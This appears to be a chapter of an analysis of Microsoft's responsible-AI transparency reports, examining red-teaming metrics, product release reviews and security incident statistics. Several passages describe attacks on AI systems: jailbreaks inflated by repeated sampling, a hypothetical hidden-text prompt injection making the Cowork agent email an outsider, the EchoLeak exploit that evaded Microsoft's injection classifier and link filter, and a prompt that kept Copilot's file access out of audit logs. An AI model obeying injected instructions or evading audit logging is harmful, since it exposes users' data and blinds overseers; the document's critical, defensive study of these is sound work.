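Microsoft could publish the results of its attacks as percentages, though this might not solve the problem. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of a set of harmful requests that testers get the system to comply with. With this figure, a company could show that the rate had fallen from one year to the next.

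Microsoft acknowledged in 2026 that its Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a group within Microsoft Research, had found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft cites in an endnote to that statement, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must measure the same kind of thing, and each must measure it accurately.

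Their main example of a failure of the first condition is an earlier study by other researchers of two "jailbreaks", which are methods for getting a model past its safety training. The study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival, but the researchers gave the two methods very different numbers of attempts. They generated one response to each harmful request with the rival method. With their own, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 model settings, and then had a scoring model pick the most promising one.

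So many attempts can make even a weak attack look powerful. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of working each time. The chance that it fails 392 times in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 392 times, or about 0.02. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same attack thus has a success rate of 1 percent if testers try it once and 98 percent if they try it 392 times and count any success. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often a single attempt works and the second how often a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. A company that reported the second figure one year and the first the next would appear to have made its product much safer, even if it had changed nothing.

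Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and gave each one, unaltered, to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88 percent on that model, and most of the others scored below 60 percent. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that some sophisticated attacks do little better than repeating the original request many times.

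Errors by the judge can break the second condition. In another example from the paper, two systems are equally unsafe: each gives a harmful response to half of the attacks. An AI judge classifies 80 percent of the responses correctly for both systems. Yet the attacks' measured success rate is expected to be 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. The table shows how this can happen with 100 attacks on each system, using the error rates that the paper's figures imply.

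| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
| Attacks the judge counts as successful | 46 | 60 |
| Responses the judge gets right | 80 | 80 |

System B looks less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. To detect this, a reader would need to know how often the judge misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones, separately for each system. Reporting only that the judge is 80 percent accurate would not reveal the problem.

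The choice of requests matters too, because a high success rate on harmless requests is weak evidence of danger. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one request in ten would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied.

Red teaming is still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism tests meant to show that a failure is possible, and much of the AI Red Team's work is of this kind. One successful theft of private data proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. Their criticism applies more directly to the automated measurement that Microsoft runs alongside its red teaming. As Microsoft described it in 2025, one AI model plays an adversarial user, a second labels the target's responses, and software calculates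 the share that is harmful. Microsoft checks the labels against human judgments and improves them as needed, but it did not publish the error rates.

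## Accounts of individual release reviews

The case studies in Microsoft's reports are the company's own accounts of how individual products passed its checks. Most follow the order of map, measure and manage, so a reader can trace one product from its first list of risks to its launch, which annual counts do not allow.

The chapters on building, releasing and using AI contain 16 of these accounts, and Microsoft published four more online with the 2026 report. Fourteen of the 20 concern the release of a Microsoft product or feature. The table lists the ten of those 14 that appear in the reports themselves.

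| Report | Product | What it does | Sensitive Use review | Test results given as figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Copilot Studio | Lets customers build chatbots | Not mentioned | Pass rate on suitable questions: 88.6% to 95.7%; citation accuracy: 85% to 90% |
| 2024 | GitHub Copilot | Suggests computer code | Not mentioned | Productivity and satisfaction only |
| 2024 | Copilot for Security | Helps analysts investigate attacks | Yes | None |
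| 2025 | Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 | Small language models | Not mentioned | Harmful output: down 75% on average (Phi-3); inferring sensitive traits from voices: 27% to 0.4% (Phi-4) |
| 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Setting to turn web search on or off | Not mentioned | None |
| 2025 | Copilot Voice | Spoken conversation | Yes | None |
| 2025 | Smart Impression | Drafts part of a radiology report | Yes | Half of drafts accepted unchanged |
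| 2026 | MAI-Image-1 and -2 | Generate images | Not mentioned | None |
| 2026 | Copilot Cowork | Carries out office tasks | Yes | None |
| 2026 | Copilot Health | Answers health questions | Yes | None |

*Principles and approach*, a page on Microsoft's website, summarizes the four online accounts. Two are about AI that remembers past conversations. One of these covers Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building agents, and the other covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went through a Sensitive Use review. The remaining two accounts are about Browse with Copilot, which performs tasks on websites, and Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer.

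The remaining six accounts are not about release reviews. In 2024 Microsoft described how its image generator, Designer, labels pictures as AI-generated, and how an outside organisation tested it. In 2026 the company described four AI systems used inside Microsoft or on its websites. Most of the figures in those four accounts are about efficiency, such as a 20 percent rise in the number of cases its human resources staff handled.

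### Phi and the break-fix cycle

Some of the Phi language models are small enough to run on a phone. Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024, Phi-3.5 in August, and Phi-4 models from December to January. The team follows a routine it calls "break-fix", which Microsoft described in 2025 as five steps:

1. *Curate data.* The team adapts public datasets and generates new examples aimed at weaknesses it has already found.
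2. *Train.* It uses this safety data in the last stage of training, when the model learns from sample answers and from pairs of better and worse answers.
3. *Evaluate.* It runs a wide range of safety tests and picks the versions that should go on to red teaming.
4. *Red-team.* Testers attack these release candidates.
5. *Identify weaknesses.* The team uses the results of both kinds of test to decide what data the next round needs.

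Suppose testers find that a model will write a fraudulent email if the request says it is for a film script. The team would add similar requests to the training data, paired with suitable refusals, then retrain the model and test it again. The retrained model might now refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a scene about a con artist. To check for this, the Phi-3 team used XSTest, a public set of test questions that measures both wrongful and proper refusals.

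The red teaming focused on new abilities and on risks that automated tests could not cover. Testers tried to make the version of Phi-3 that reads images identify people by their faces and solve captchas. They tried to get past Phi-3.5's safeguards with less common languages and scripts, and with Phi-4 they tested speech in eight languages.

Microsoft reported some unflattering results. Phi-3.5 sometimes refused in English when the request was in another language. The Phi-4 models were more likely to give undesirable answers when testers used persuasion or manipulated the context, and persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian.

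The main figure for Phi-3 is an average 75 percent reduction in harmful content after several rounds. The harmful share could have fallen from 40 percent to 10 or from 4 percent to 1, and a model still at 10 percent would be unsafe for most purposes. Some categories could also have barely improved, but Microsoft gave no breakdown by category in the report.

The Phi-4 figure is better because it gives the rate before and after the fix. When testers asked the model to infer sensitive traits from a user's voice, it did so for 27 percent of the prompts, most often guessing at personality or country of origin. The team then added a system safety message, an instruction the model receives with the user's request, telling it not to make such inferences. The rate fell to 0.4 percent, a relative reduction of more than 98 percent. Microsoft did not give the number of prompts, but it must have been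 at least 223, because a single failure in a smaller set would round to 0.5 percent or more.

The 0.4 percent figure applies only when the message is present. Anyone can download the Phi models, and a developer who runs one on their own computer can leave the message out, in which case the 27 percent figure is the better guide. Microsoft also did not say whether the testers tried to get the model to ignore the instruction, as someone determined to profile callers would.

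An earlier technical paper from Microsoft supports the description of the process. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (July 2024), published almost a year before the second transparency report, describes several rounds of the same five activities. It adds that they covered both single requests and longer conversations. The five-step cycle evidently predates the transparency report.

The paper came out before Phi-4, so it can't support the voice figures. For its test results, Microsoft refers readers to the technical reports and model cards (standard descriptions of a model and its limits) that it published with each release. Nobody can judge how safe Phi-3 is without knowing the rate it started from, so the 75 percent figure is best read as a summary of results published elsewhere.

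### Smart Impression

Radiologists end their reports with an "impression", a summary of the important findings and recommendations that other doctors rely on when treating the patient. Smart Impression, a feature of Microsoft's PowerScribe One software, drafts this summary from the radiologist's findings. It needed a Sensitive Use review because it uses generative AI to support decisions in healthcare.

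The main risk was that a draft would not match the findings. Before each release, the team checked for mismatches with automated tests and help from practising radiologists. They recorded kinds of error separately, such as mentioning a finding absent from the report or leaving out a finding's location in the body.

Microsoft linked the resulting safeguards to requirements from the Sensitive Uses team. The feature produces a draft only when the radiologist asks for one. The radiologist then sees a notice that the text is AI-generated and needs checking, and must review and approve the draft before it can enter the patient's record. Radiologists can also report problems from within the software.

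Microsoft released the feature in stages. In a private preview, over 100 radiologists in the United States used it on 40,000 reports. The team interviewed radiologists in two rounds and visited three sites, then made changes and opened a public preview. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits.

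The two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the second must include the first. About a quarter of the drafts therefore needed minor edits, and slightly more than a quarter needed larger changes or went unused. The 40,000 reports come from the private preview and the acceptance rates from the end of the public one, so they can't be combined to estimate how many drafts radiologists accepted unchanged.

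These figures help a hospital judge whether the tool saves time. They are weaker evidence of safety because they measure what radiologists did with the drafts, not whether the drafts were right. A tired radiologist may approve a draft that omits a finding, and another may rewrite an accurate draft because they dislike its style. The team's records of mismatches would be more direct evidence of safety, but Microsoft did not publish the rates.

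### MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1 in fall 2025 and MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. Both models generate pictures from written descriptions. The teams identified explicit violence, nudity and harm to children as the main risks. Before testing, they removed such material from the training data so that the models would be less able to depict it in detail.

Microsoft described the testing of MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

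1. The team tested the model without any filters. It could produce some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks such as coded messages and unusual phrasing.
2. The team turned on filters that check both the user's request and the finished image. They worked well overall but missed some unusual cases.
3. With the filters on, the team ran its own set of adversarial requests. A small number of images needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
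4. The team tested the improved filters on a public benchmarking platform. The filters blocked more images, and the cases that remained were highly ambiguous.
5. The team reviewed child safety separately. It found that the model could add children to scenes when the user hadn't asked for them, for example in a picture of "people jumping on a trampoline".

After the fifth step the team made the filters more sensitive, knowing this would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft considered this acceptable because the risk was serious. The decision is the clearest trade-off in the 2026 release accounts, but without figures a reader can't tell how much safety improved or how many more harmless pictures the filters blocked.

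MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. People also reviewed more than 2,000 of its images from a private benchmarking exercise and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft called these ambiguous too, citing an image of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the team rated the model's risk as low, in line with MAI-Image-1's.

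"A very small number" of 2,000 images could mean two (0.1 percent) or twenty (1 percent). At those rates, a million user-generated images would include 1,000 or 10,000 potentially harmful ones. Microsoft must know the number, because people reviewed the images by hand.

A sample of this size also has limits when reviewers find nothing. Suppose a certain kind of harmful image appears in 0.15 percent of a model's output, or about one picture in 670. The chance that a random sample of 2,000 contains none is:

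(1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even if reviewers saw no example of a given harm in the 2,000 images, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15 percent. That assumes the test requests resembled those of real users. If they were tamer, the true rate could be higher, and Microsoft did not say what kind of requests produced the images.

Besides running these tests, Microsoft added stricter filtering of images involving children before offering MAI-Image-2 to developers through Foundry. For consumer products such as Bing Image Creator, it also used automated checks on the generated images. These measures make harmful images less likely to reach users, but Microsoft gave no figures for how many they stop.

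### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that can send emails, attach files, schedule meetings and manage a calendar in response to written instructions. Microsoft wrote that Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. However, none of the three criteria for such a review mentions agents, and Microsoft did not say which one Cowork met.

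One of the safeguards suggests that Cowork could fall under the criterion on legal status and life opportunities. The product refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. An employer could use such an assessment to decide on a promotion or a dismissal.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified three groups of risks: jailbreaks and prompt injection, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work. The product team then built its own tests for these risks. It reported "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance but did not give the baseline, which could be an earlier version of Cowork, Cowork before the new safeguards, or a different agent.

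Microsoft described these safeguards, which supplement those already in Microsoft 365:

- Cowork asks for approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions.
- It can reach only the data and functions that the user can already reach.
- It treats material from outside sources with caution and warns the user about suspected prompt injection.
- It labels its output so that recipients know AI helped to produce it.

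In another invented example, a user writes, "Summarise these three bids and email the summary to my team." The user has already given permission to send an email, so under the exception in the first safeguard, as Microsoft describes it, Cowork need not ask again. If one of the bids contains hidden text telling the agent to copy in an outsider, Cowork might treat the extra recipient as covered by the original permission and send the email without asking. Microsoft did not explain whether it would. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft wrote that Cowork needs explicit approval for sensitive actions, without mentioning the exception.

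Microsoft described Cowork's protections but did not say which ones the reviewers required and which the product team had planned anyway. It was more explicit about Smart Impression, writing that the team added safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements.

Microsoft offered Cowork through its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It staged the release to find problems in real use and confirm that the safeguards worked. The company did not report any problems from those months or say whether any had led it to delay or change the wider release.

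### Fewer results as figures

In 2025 Microsoft gave numerical test results in two of its four release accounts, those on Phi and Smart Impression. In 2026 it gave none in its three accounts. Cowork had custom evaluations and reviewers went through the MAI-Image-2 pictures one by one, but Microsoft chose to describe the results in words. Three products are a small sample, and image safety may be harder to express as a single rate than how often radiologists accept a draft.

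Most of the numbers in the 2026 release accounts measure effort. For example, Microsoft reported that more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, took part in human evaluations of Copilot Health, a section of Copilot where people can ask health questions and add their medical records. Microsoft lists the clinicians among its accomplishments on the report's web page. It did not publish how often they judged an answer unsafe, or how often Copilot Health failed to ask for a detail it needed.

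Microsoft's own example illustrates the second risk. A user mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, which could mean the pain is much more serious. The team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions in such cases. The share of test conversations in which it asked the right question would have been informative. Microsoft released the product to selected adult users in the United States in May 2026.

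The 2025 report describes the review of Copilot Voice before its release in October 2024. Internal and external red teams attacked both the underlying GPT-4o model and the finished product, with and without its safeguards. Because the system might imitate a real person's voice, Microsoft built a mechanism that blocks speech too different from the voices on offer. The report includes no figures for how often the imitation occurred or how often the mechanism catches it.

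The 2024 accounts are mixed. The Copilot Studio team rewrote the model's instructions and raised the pass rate on suitable questions from 88.6 to 95.7 percent. For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft wrote that the team tested for insecure code, but the results it published were about productivity. They include a study of 450 developers at the consulting firm Accenture, 90 percent of whom reported writing better code with the tool, but developers' opinions of their code are weak evidence of whether it is secure.

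The best-documented failures are in Microsoft's 2024 account of Designer. NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, tried to make Designer illustrate well-known false stories about politics, elections and international affairs. About 33 of the 275 images (12 percent) contained problematic content. Microsoft improved the safeguards, reran the prompts that had failed and reported that 3.6 percent of the images were problematic.

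It isn't clear what the 3.6 percent is a share of. If Microsoft made one new image for each of the 33 or so prompts that had produced problematic images, 3.6 percent would be 1.2 images, which is impossible. The figure may refer to all 275 original images, in which case about ten were still problematic and nearly a third of those prompts still produced problematic images. Or Microsoft may have made several images per prompt, in which case the improvement was much larger. Microsoft was retesting prompts it already knew about, so the result may overstate how well Designer handles new ones.

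The phrases in the 2026 report can mislead in the same way as a percentage given without its test conditions, and they convey less. "A very small number" also depends on which requests were chosen and who decides what counts as harmful, and readers can't compare it with anything. A figure given with the number of tests and a description of the requests would be more useful than either.

Microsoft added other kinds of detail in 2026. Its five-step account of MAI-Image-1 explains how the team layered its tests and why it accepted some wrongly blocked pictures, which is more than the 2025 account of Copilot Voice offers. Another company could use it to organise its own testing. But it is less useful than the 2025 account to customers who want to know how the finished product performs.

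### Only products that passed

All 14 release accounts, including the four online, cover products or features that Microsoft released, and none ends with a refusal or a withdrawal. Some titles, such as "Safely deploying Copilot Studio" and "Safely releasing the Phi family of small language models", indicate this outcome. The teams went on to reduce most of the problems that the accounts describe.

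Fara-7B comes closest to a release with reservations. Microsoft released the model but left several precautions to its users. *Fara-7B*, a post on the company's research site, recommends running the model in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems), monitoring what it does, and keeping it away from sensitive data and high-risk uses.

The ten accounts in the reports don't state any result that a product had to reach before launch either. Where Microsoft explained how it judged a product safe enough, it relied partly on comparisons with other models. The Phi team compared its release candidates with similar models already on the market, and responsible AI experts helped decide when the candidates were "sufficiently safe". The MAI-Image-2 team compared that model's risk with that of MAI-Image-1.

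Comparison is a practical method when nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of harmful output, but the standard changes with whatever a team compares its product to. If each new version of a model produced harmful output 10 percent more often than the last, every team could call its version roughly consistent with the previous one, yet the rate would nearly double after seven versions. Nothing suggests that this has happened at Microsoft, but a fixed threshold would prevent it.

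Microsoft's selection of products leans towards difficult cases. Six of the 14 went through a Sensitive Use review, although Microsoft handled fewer than one Sensitive Use case for every five generative AI reviews in the latest period. Choosing products with more at stake makes sense, because readers would learn little from an account of a minor feature, but it leaves them with almost no information about the routine reviews that make up most of the work.

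Microsoft can fairly reply that it never offered the case studies as a representative sample. In 2023 it promised to include examples of responsible AI measures in practice, and in 2026 it presented the case studies as illustrations of how its reviews work. On this view, the fact that none of the 14 accounts describes a refusal is no evidence that reviewers never refuse, and criticising the accounts as unrepresentative misses their purpose.

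The reply is right about what readers can infer, but it doesn't explain why every illustration ends the same way. Reviewers who can impose requirements before a launch must sometimes face a product that doesn't meet them, and how they handle that is the part of the process outsiders understand least. Microsoft could show how a refusal works by describing one such case, without naming the product or the customer. The account could include what the team wanted to build, which risk it could not reduce, who made the decision, and whether the team appealed.

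The accounts are easier to check than the annual counts because users can see many of the safeguards they describe. A radiologist can see whether Smart Impression stays off until someone asks for a draft. An administrator can look for the setting that turns off web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an option the company added in November 2024 after customers asked for it. A Cowork customer can send the agent an email with harmless hidden instructions and see whether it gives a warning. Researchers can test Phi-4 most thoroughly because they can download the model, write their own questions about speakers' voices, and measure how often it answers them with and without a safety message.

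## Incident and vulnerability statistics

Some problems get past reviews and red teaming and are found only after release. Microsoft at first described only its procedures for handling them, but in 2026 it published figures from the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that investigates flaws in the company's products.

The figures mix several terms that are easy to confuse. A submission is a report sent to the MSRC. If it merits investigation, staff open a case, which may or may not confirm a vulnerability (a weakness an attacker could use). An incident is an event serious enough for Microsoft to assemble a response team. The company has published totals for submissions and cases, but its accounts of post-release work don't give the number of incidents.

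### From procedures to figures

In 2024 Microsoft wrote that its teams monitor products after release, collect feedback and have ways to withdraw a faulty version. The team behind Copilot for Security, for example, dealt with responsible AI issues every week during the product's phased release. Microsoft did not say how many issues there were.

A year later, Microsoft explained the process in more detail. Concerns may come from automated detection, outside researchers or employees, who can stay anonymous. Experts assess each concern and, if it is serious enough, specialists coordinate the repair and look for the root cause. When Microsoft confirms a flaw in one AI service, it also opens cases for other services that use similar models.

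The 2025 report also contains Microsoft's first finding about incidents. Microsoft wrote that none of the 2024 incidents resulted from an AI malfunction or from harmless use, and that all of them included patterns of malicious use. The report doesn't give the total number of incidents, so readers can't tell how many this finding covers.

The finding also depends on what Microsoft counts as an incident. If Copilot gives an employee a wrong sales figure and the employee repeats it to a customer, the mistake would probably not trigger an incident response. If such ordinary errors are rarely counted, nearly all recorded incidents will be malicious, however often the product fails. Microsoft adapted its AI response process from its long-standing software security process, which makes it more likely that ordinary errors are left out.

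Malicious use can also involve a product flaw. A prompt injection attack, for example, succeeds only because of a weakness in the system.

The only case Microsoft described at length was clearly criminal. An international group collected customers' login details from public websites and used them to break into AI services. The group then altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off the access, went to court, seized a website and named four of the developers. It did not say how many customers' accounts the group had used.

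In its 2026 account of post-release work, Microsoft did not repeat the finding for 2025. It reported that its Security Response Center (MSRC) received over 11,000 submissions that year, of which more than 600 became "full AI safety or security cases". It also said it had written response plans for 13 types of AI incident.

### Does the 11,000 cover AI alone?

Microsoft did not say. The two endnotes attached to the figures concern the cases and don't mention the 11,000.

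Microsoft's wording leaves unclear whether all 11,000 submissions concerned AI. The MSRC handles flaws in all Microsoft products, and the phrase "full AI safety or security cases" could distinguish the AI cases from the rest, in which case the 11,000 would include reports about Windows and Xbox. But Microsoft also wrote that the most frequent subjects of "these submissions" were malicious use, weapons-related risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and command injection, which means slipping instructions into a system. Weapons are unlikely to be a leading subject of reports about all Microsoft software. However, "these submissions" could refer only to the 600 or so that became cases.

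Other Microsoft figures give some sense of scale. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* (2025), researchers submitted 1,469 reports that qualified for Microsoft's reward programme between July 2024 and June 2025, across all products. The 11,000 is more than seven times as many, but it presumably includes reports that earned no reward. One hacking contest on Copilot and cloud services drew more than 600 submissions, according to Microsoft (2025), so AI reports could plausibly number in the thousands.

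If all 11,000 submissions were about AI, about 5.5 percent became cases and Microsoft set aside the rest at an early stage. If they covered every product, the 5.5 percent mostly reflects how much of the MSRC's work concerns AI, and the rate at which AI reports become cases is unknown. Until Microsoft clarifies what the submissions covered, the 11,000 is not a reliable count of AI problems.

### The cases by impact

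Microsoft sorted its 2025 cases into 13 categories in a chart but did not define them. The explanations below follow ordinary security usage where it exists. The last column is a calculation, explained after the table.

| Category | Meaning | Share | Cases, if the total was 807 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | The behaviour falls outside Microsoft's definition of a security flaw | 28.0% | 226 |
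| Information disclosure | Someone can see data they should not see | 21.3% | 172 |
| AI-derived harm | Apparently, the AI produces harmful content | 13.0% | 105 |
| Spoofing | A person or program can pass itself off as another | 7.8% | 63 |
| Not a safety harm | Apparently, the reported content is not harmful enough to count | 7.4% | 60 |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone can gain powers beyond their permissions | 5.6% | 45 |
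| Remote code execution | An attacker can run their own code on another machine | 5.0% | 40 |
| No repro | Microsoft could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% | 36 |
| Defense in depth | One layer of protection is weak, but others remain | 2.7% | 22 |
| Tampering | Someone can change data without permission | 2.1% | 17 |
| Security feature bypass | Someone can get around a protection | 1.9% | 15 |
| Denial of service | Someone can make a service unavailable | 0.6% | 5 |
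| Repudiation | Someone can act without leaving proof | 0.1% | 1 |

The smallest category makes it possible to estimate the total. A share that rounds to 0.1 percent must be below 0.15 percent, and the category must contain at least one case. The total must therefore be greater than:

1 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 666.7

So there were at least 667 cases, which fits "more than 600". Using all 13 percentages raises the minimum to 807, the smallest whole number of cases that could produce them all. This assumes that each case belongs to one category and that Microsoft rounded every share in the usual way. A company with 807 cases would normally write "more than 800", so the chart may cover a wider set of cases than the text does, or Microsoft may have adjusted a percentage to make the column add up to 100. The minimum of 667 is safer because it depends on only one percentage.

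In an endnote, Microsoft called the case data "inherently noisy" and the results "directional rather than precise measurements", so the difference between tampering at 2.1 percent and security feature bypass at 1.9 percent probably means nothing. The gap between information disclosure and denial of service is large enough that it would remain even if many cases were misclassified.

Microsoft classified 39.9 percent of the cases as "not a vulnerability", "not a safety harm" or "no repro", meaning that it either decided the report was outside its definitions or couldn't reproduce the problem. Information disclosure and AI-derived harm account for 57 percent of the remaining cases. In another endnote, Microsoft states that actionable issues "remain concentrated" in these two categories, which implies a comparison with an earlier period, but it gave no earlier figures.

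The definitions come from Microsoft's public AI bug bar. Under it, getting Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour, does not count as a vulnerability, though another company might count it as one. Microsoft also revises the document in light of incidents, so the 28 percent could change next year even if researchers report the same problems. Readers may check the wrong rules, because the link beside the 28 percent figure leads to Microsoft's severity classification for Windows, while the AI version is in a different endnote.

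The 13 percent for AI-derived harm comes from cases people reported to a security team, so it doesn't measure how often AI harms people. A security researcher is far more likely to file such a report than a teenager who has received dangerous advice from a chatbot. Child sexual abuse material is largely missing by design, because the MSRC can't accept reports of it, according to Microsoft's bug bar, and directs people to other reporting channels. Microsoft did not say whether it added reports from those channels to the figures.

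### The gap in the audit log

Microsoft gave one extended example from its post-release work. Outside researchers had found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the Unified Audit Log, the record organisations use to see who did what in Microsoft 365. A separate Microsoft logging system had captured the activity, so the company analysed over 90 million security logs to identify customers the fault might have affected. It found no evidence of customer harm and no confirmed exploitation, and it fixed the fault.

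The description matches a fault that Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio made public in August 2025. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally recorded the access, but it stayed empty if the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), which draws on Korman's article, describes the fault as a gap in the contents of the audit records for files stored in SharePoint Online.

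| | Microsoft, 2026 report | Korman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could cause the gap | Attackers | Any Copilot user, even by accident |
| How new it was | "Novel" | Another researcher had disclosed it a year earlier |
| Severity | Not given | "Important", according to what Microsoft told him |
| Dates | None | Reported on 4 July; full fix due on 17 August |
| Possible effect | No evidence of customer harm | Incomplete logs at organisations that used Copilot before 18 August |
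| Notice to customers | Not mentioned | Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the fault |

The accounts agree that the fault existed and that Microsoft repaired it. They differ most on what kind of problem it was. Microsoft presented it as a possible method of attack, but Korman came across it while testing a product of his own that relied on the log. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the case as unintentional.

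Korman's account also casts doubt on the word "novel". He says he later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same fault a year before. If so, Copilot already had a malfunction in 2024 that could occur during harmless use. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding about the incidents of 2024, because the company may never have treated the fault as an incident, but it shows that the finding may leave out faults that outsiders had already disclosed.

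Korman's main complaint was about disclosure. He asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability. Microsoft first replied that it issues these numbers when customers must act, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. After he objected, it said it had rated the fault "important" rather than "critical". Pistachio's article concedes that this second explanation fits Microsoft's policy, though Korman disagrees with the policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it did not plan to disclose the fault at all.

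Korman argued that customers needed to know about the fault because companies use audit logs to investigate departing employees, provide evidence in lawsuits and comply with health privacy law. In Microsoft's defense, Copilot is designed to show users only files they already have permission to open, so the fault hid their access to files but did not give them access to more. Microsoft also had a second record it could search. Korman's employer sells security products and benefits from the attention, but Microsoft's later account confirms the central facts.

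But a second record inside Microsoft doesn't fill the gaps in the customer's own log. Microsoft wrote that the fix restored "expected audit log coverage", but didn't say whether it had filled in the missing entries. "No confirmed exploitation" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it's hard to tell a user's motive from logs. An employee who wants a tidy summary and one who is stealing documents might both tell Copilot to leave out the link.

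In the 2026 report, Microsoft gave its own account of the fault, about a year after telling Korman it would stay silent. But the account doesn't give dates for the period when logs were unreliable, so an administrator could do little with it. Microsoft investigated which customers the fault might have affected, but did not publish how many there were or whether it had contacted them.

### EchoLeak

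A more dangerous flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot became public on 11 June 2025. Researchers at Aim Labs, who named it EchoLeak, had found that an attacker could steal company data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. They told Microsoft in January and the company completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack combined several ways around Copilot's defences, including evading Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and getting past a safeguard that removes links. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that there was no evidence criminals had used it. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive customer data, according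 to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*.

EchoLeak received a CVE number even though customers did not need to do anything. This weakens the first explanation Microsoft gave Korman but fits the second, because Microsoft rated EchoLeak "critical".

Neither the incident pages of the 2025 report nor the post-release account in the 2026 report names EchoLeak. The 2025 omission is easy to defend, because that report mainly covers 2024 and was published nine days after the flaw became public. The 2026 omission is harder to explain, since that report's case figures cover 2025, when Microsoft was told of the flaw, patched it and issued a public advisory.

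EchoLeak is probably in those figures anyway. The advisory called it "AI command injection" that let an attacker "disclose information", so it would naturally count as information disclosure. If the total was 807, EchoLeak was one of 172 such cases, with the same weight in the chart as a minor leak.

Microsoft discusses the general problem in an endnote to the 2026 report, where it acknowledges that prompt injection can get past its detection and says it designs its systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. This is candid and useful advice for customers, but naming EchoLeak would have given them a real example of a successful attack.

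### Severity, repair times and people affected

Microsoft's figures classify cases by type of impact, not severity. Under the Microsoft bug bar, a prompt injection flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data is rated critical if it requires no action from the victim, and important if the victim has to click. Both would count as information disclosure in the chart. Microsoft already assigns these ratings to vulnerabilities, so it could publish the number at each level, as it could for red-teaming findings.

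The bug bar classifies reports of harmful content only as in scope or out of scope, without rating their severity. Microsoft could still divide the 13 percent among the bug bar's content categories, which include self-harm, hate speech, election integrity and unfair treatment. Readers could then tell whether the cases were mostly offensive language or mostly encouragement of suicide.

The 2026 case statistics also omit how long Microsoft took to fix problems. The audit-log fault took 44 days from Korman's report to the planned date of the full fix, though Copilot's behaviour had begun to change within a week. EchoLeak, reported in January and fixed in May, took between three and five months. It was the more serious flaw and may have taken longer because it was harder to fix. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the median repair time at each severity level could show whether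 there is one.

The number of people affected is also missing. It can't be inferred from the 90 million logs, which show the size of Microsoft's search, because a single customer can generate many entries. The chart doesn't separate flaws that attackers used from flaws that researchers found first, which is often the most important distinction for customers. It also doesn't name the products involved, so an organisation that uses only GitHub Copilot can't tell whether any of the cases concerned that product.

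## What the reports say about frontier risk and about everyday harms

In 2025 outsiders wrote to Microsoft's security team about both weapons-related risks and leaked data, which the company manages under different policies. Frontier risk is large-scale harm from highly capable models, such as help with biological or cyber weapons, or loss of human control. Everyday harms come from the ordinary use or misuse of released products, such as an abusive image, a scam, or a wrong answer about a symptom. The transparency reports contain a lot about everyday harms and the safeguards against them. Their material on frontier risk is mostly about policy and research, and includes very little about what Microsoft found when it tested its own models.

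### The Frontier Governance Framework

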